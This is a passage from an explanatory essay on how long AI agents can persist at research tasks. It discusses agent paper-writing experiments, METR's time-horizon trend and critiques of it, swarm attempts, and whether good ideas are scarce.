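The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. There were only two papers, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them were publicly sceptical of rapid self-improvement by AI. They released the reviews and records so that others could check their interpretation.

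When they repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the agent had the opposite resource problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It tried many hypotheses first and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It did find a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

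Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra weeks would have changed the outcome, because the first two agents left so much of their budgets unused. This is plausible for those agents, but nobody tested it. Newer models have appeared since, and a system that managed its time better might make good use of a month.

Accumulating understanding may be a harder problem. An agent on a long project has to compress its record of earlier work, and these agents gradually lost track of explicit instructions about page limits and exploration time. A software fault also reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each reset erased some of what the agent had learned. Kirgis and colleagues cite another experiment, by Epoch AI, in which leading models could keep notes on the lessons they learned from a complex board game. After 30 attempts they played no better, whereas a person would normally have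 learned something from losing that many games.

Ten thousand agents worked on a problem about fluid flow for 88 hours and found a proof. The goal was fixed and a computer could check the answer, so the agents never had to decide what would count as success or whether to change the question.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something that sounds close to commitment. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles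 about every 3.6 months.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours. That is a little over six doublings, so if the trend continued, models would succeed at year-long tasks half the time by late 2028 and reach Darwin's twenty years in early 2030.

The horizon describes the task, though, not how long the agent works. A model might finish a 27-hour task in one hour, which would show skill but not much persistence. The tasks also have clear goals, whereas a person who spends a year on a research problem usually spends part of that year finding out what the problem is.

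Independent analyses support the trend more than the exact numbers. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates above by about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some early progress may have looked faster than it was.

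Models' time horizons appear to be even shorter on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If horizons on real work doubled as quickly as METR's, a factor of 33 would put them about 18 months behind. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply.

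METR has also begun to test judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar is presumably lower than real usefulness. Judgement seems to be improving from a low level, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast.

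A swarm could make up for its agents' short horizons by making many attempts. As a rough model, suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every 27 hours of task length. It would complete a 270-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts, which a large swarm could manage if a computer could identify the successful one. A 540-hour task would take about a million attempts. Running more agents can therefore let a model complete somewhat longer tasks, but it uses far more compute than a model that can work reliably for that long.

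### If ideas are so cheap

The argument for commitment starts from the claim that ideas are plentiful. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that there was some truth in the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything. But he also agreed with a reply he had seen on Twitter, which asked why nobody is having any ideas if they are so cheap. He thought that AI companies had all started doing the same thing, and that there were now more companies than ideas.

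The reply is a fair observation about AI companies, which had money, staff and determination and still pursued much the same approach. But it doesn't show that nobody had other ideas. Researchers may have had some but been unable to get the computing power to try them, or managers may have preferred a method that already worked. Sutskever himself counts the ability to carry out ideas as another bottleneck.

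Nielsen has noticed something similar among programmers. A prototype that used to take three weeks now takes three hours, and many programmers find they have run short of good design ideas. They never noticed the shortage before because they had three weeks to think of the next idea while they wrote the code. If that is right, good ideas depended partly on slow work, and speeding up the work could make them scarcer, at least until people find another way to have them.

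Part of the disagreement is about what an idea is. People who call ideas plentiful usually mean ones like "species change because some individuals survive better," which several people could have thought of in an afternoon. People who call ideas scarce usually mean ones like Darwin's idea that this one process explains fossils, islands, pigeons and the human eye, which took him years to work out. A swarm can already produce as many ideas of the first kind as anyone wants. Producing the second kind would matter much more, but the agents in the Princeton tests could not do it.

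But even a quick suggestion can be valuable to someone who has already done the long work. In an interview on the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, the University of Toronto economist Kevin Bryan describes a proof he had worked on for years without success. He gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which couldn't solve it either, but its attempt included a result from another part of mathematics that he had never seen. The result was about polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and Bryan used it to finish the proof.
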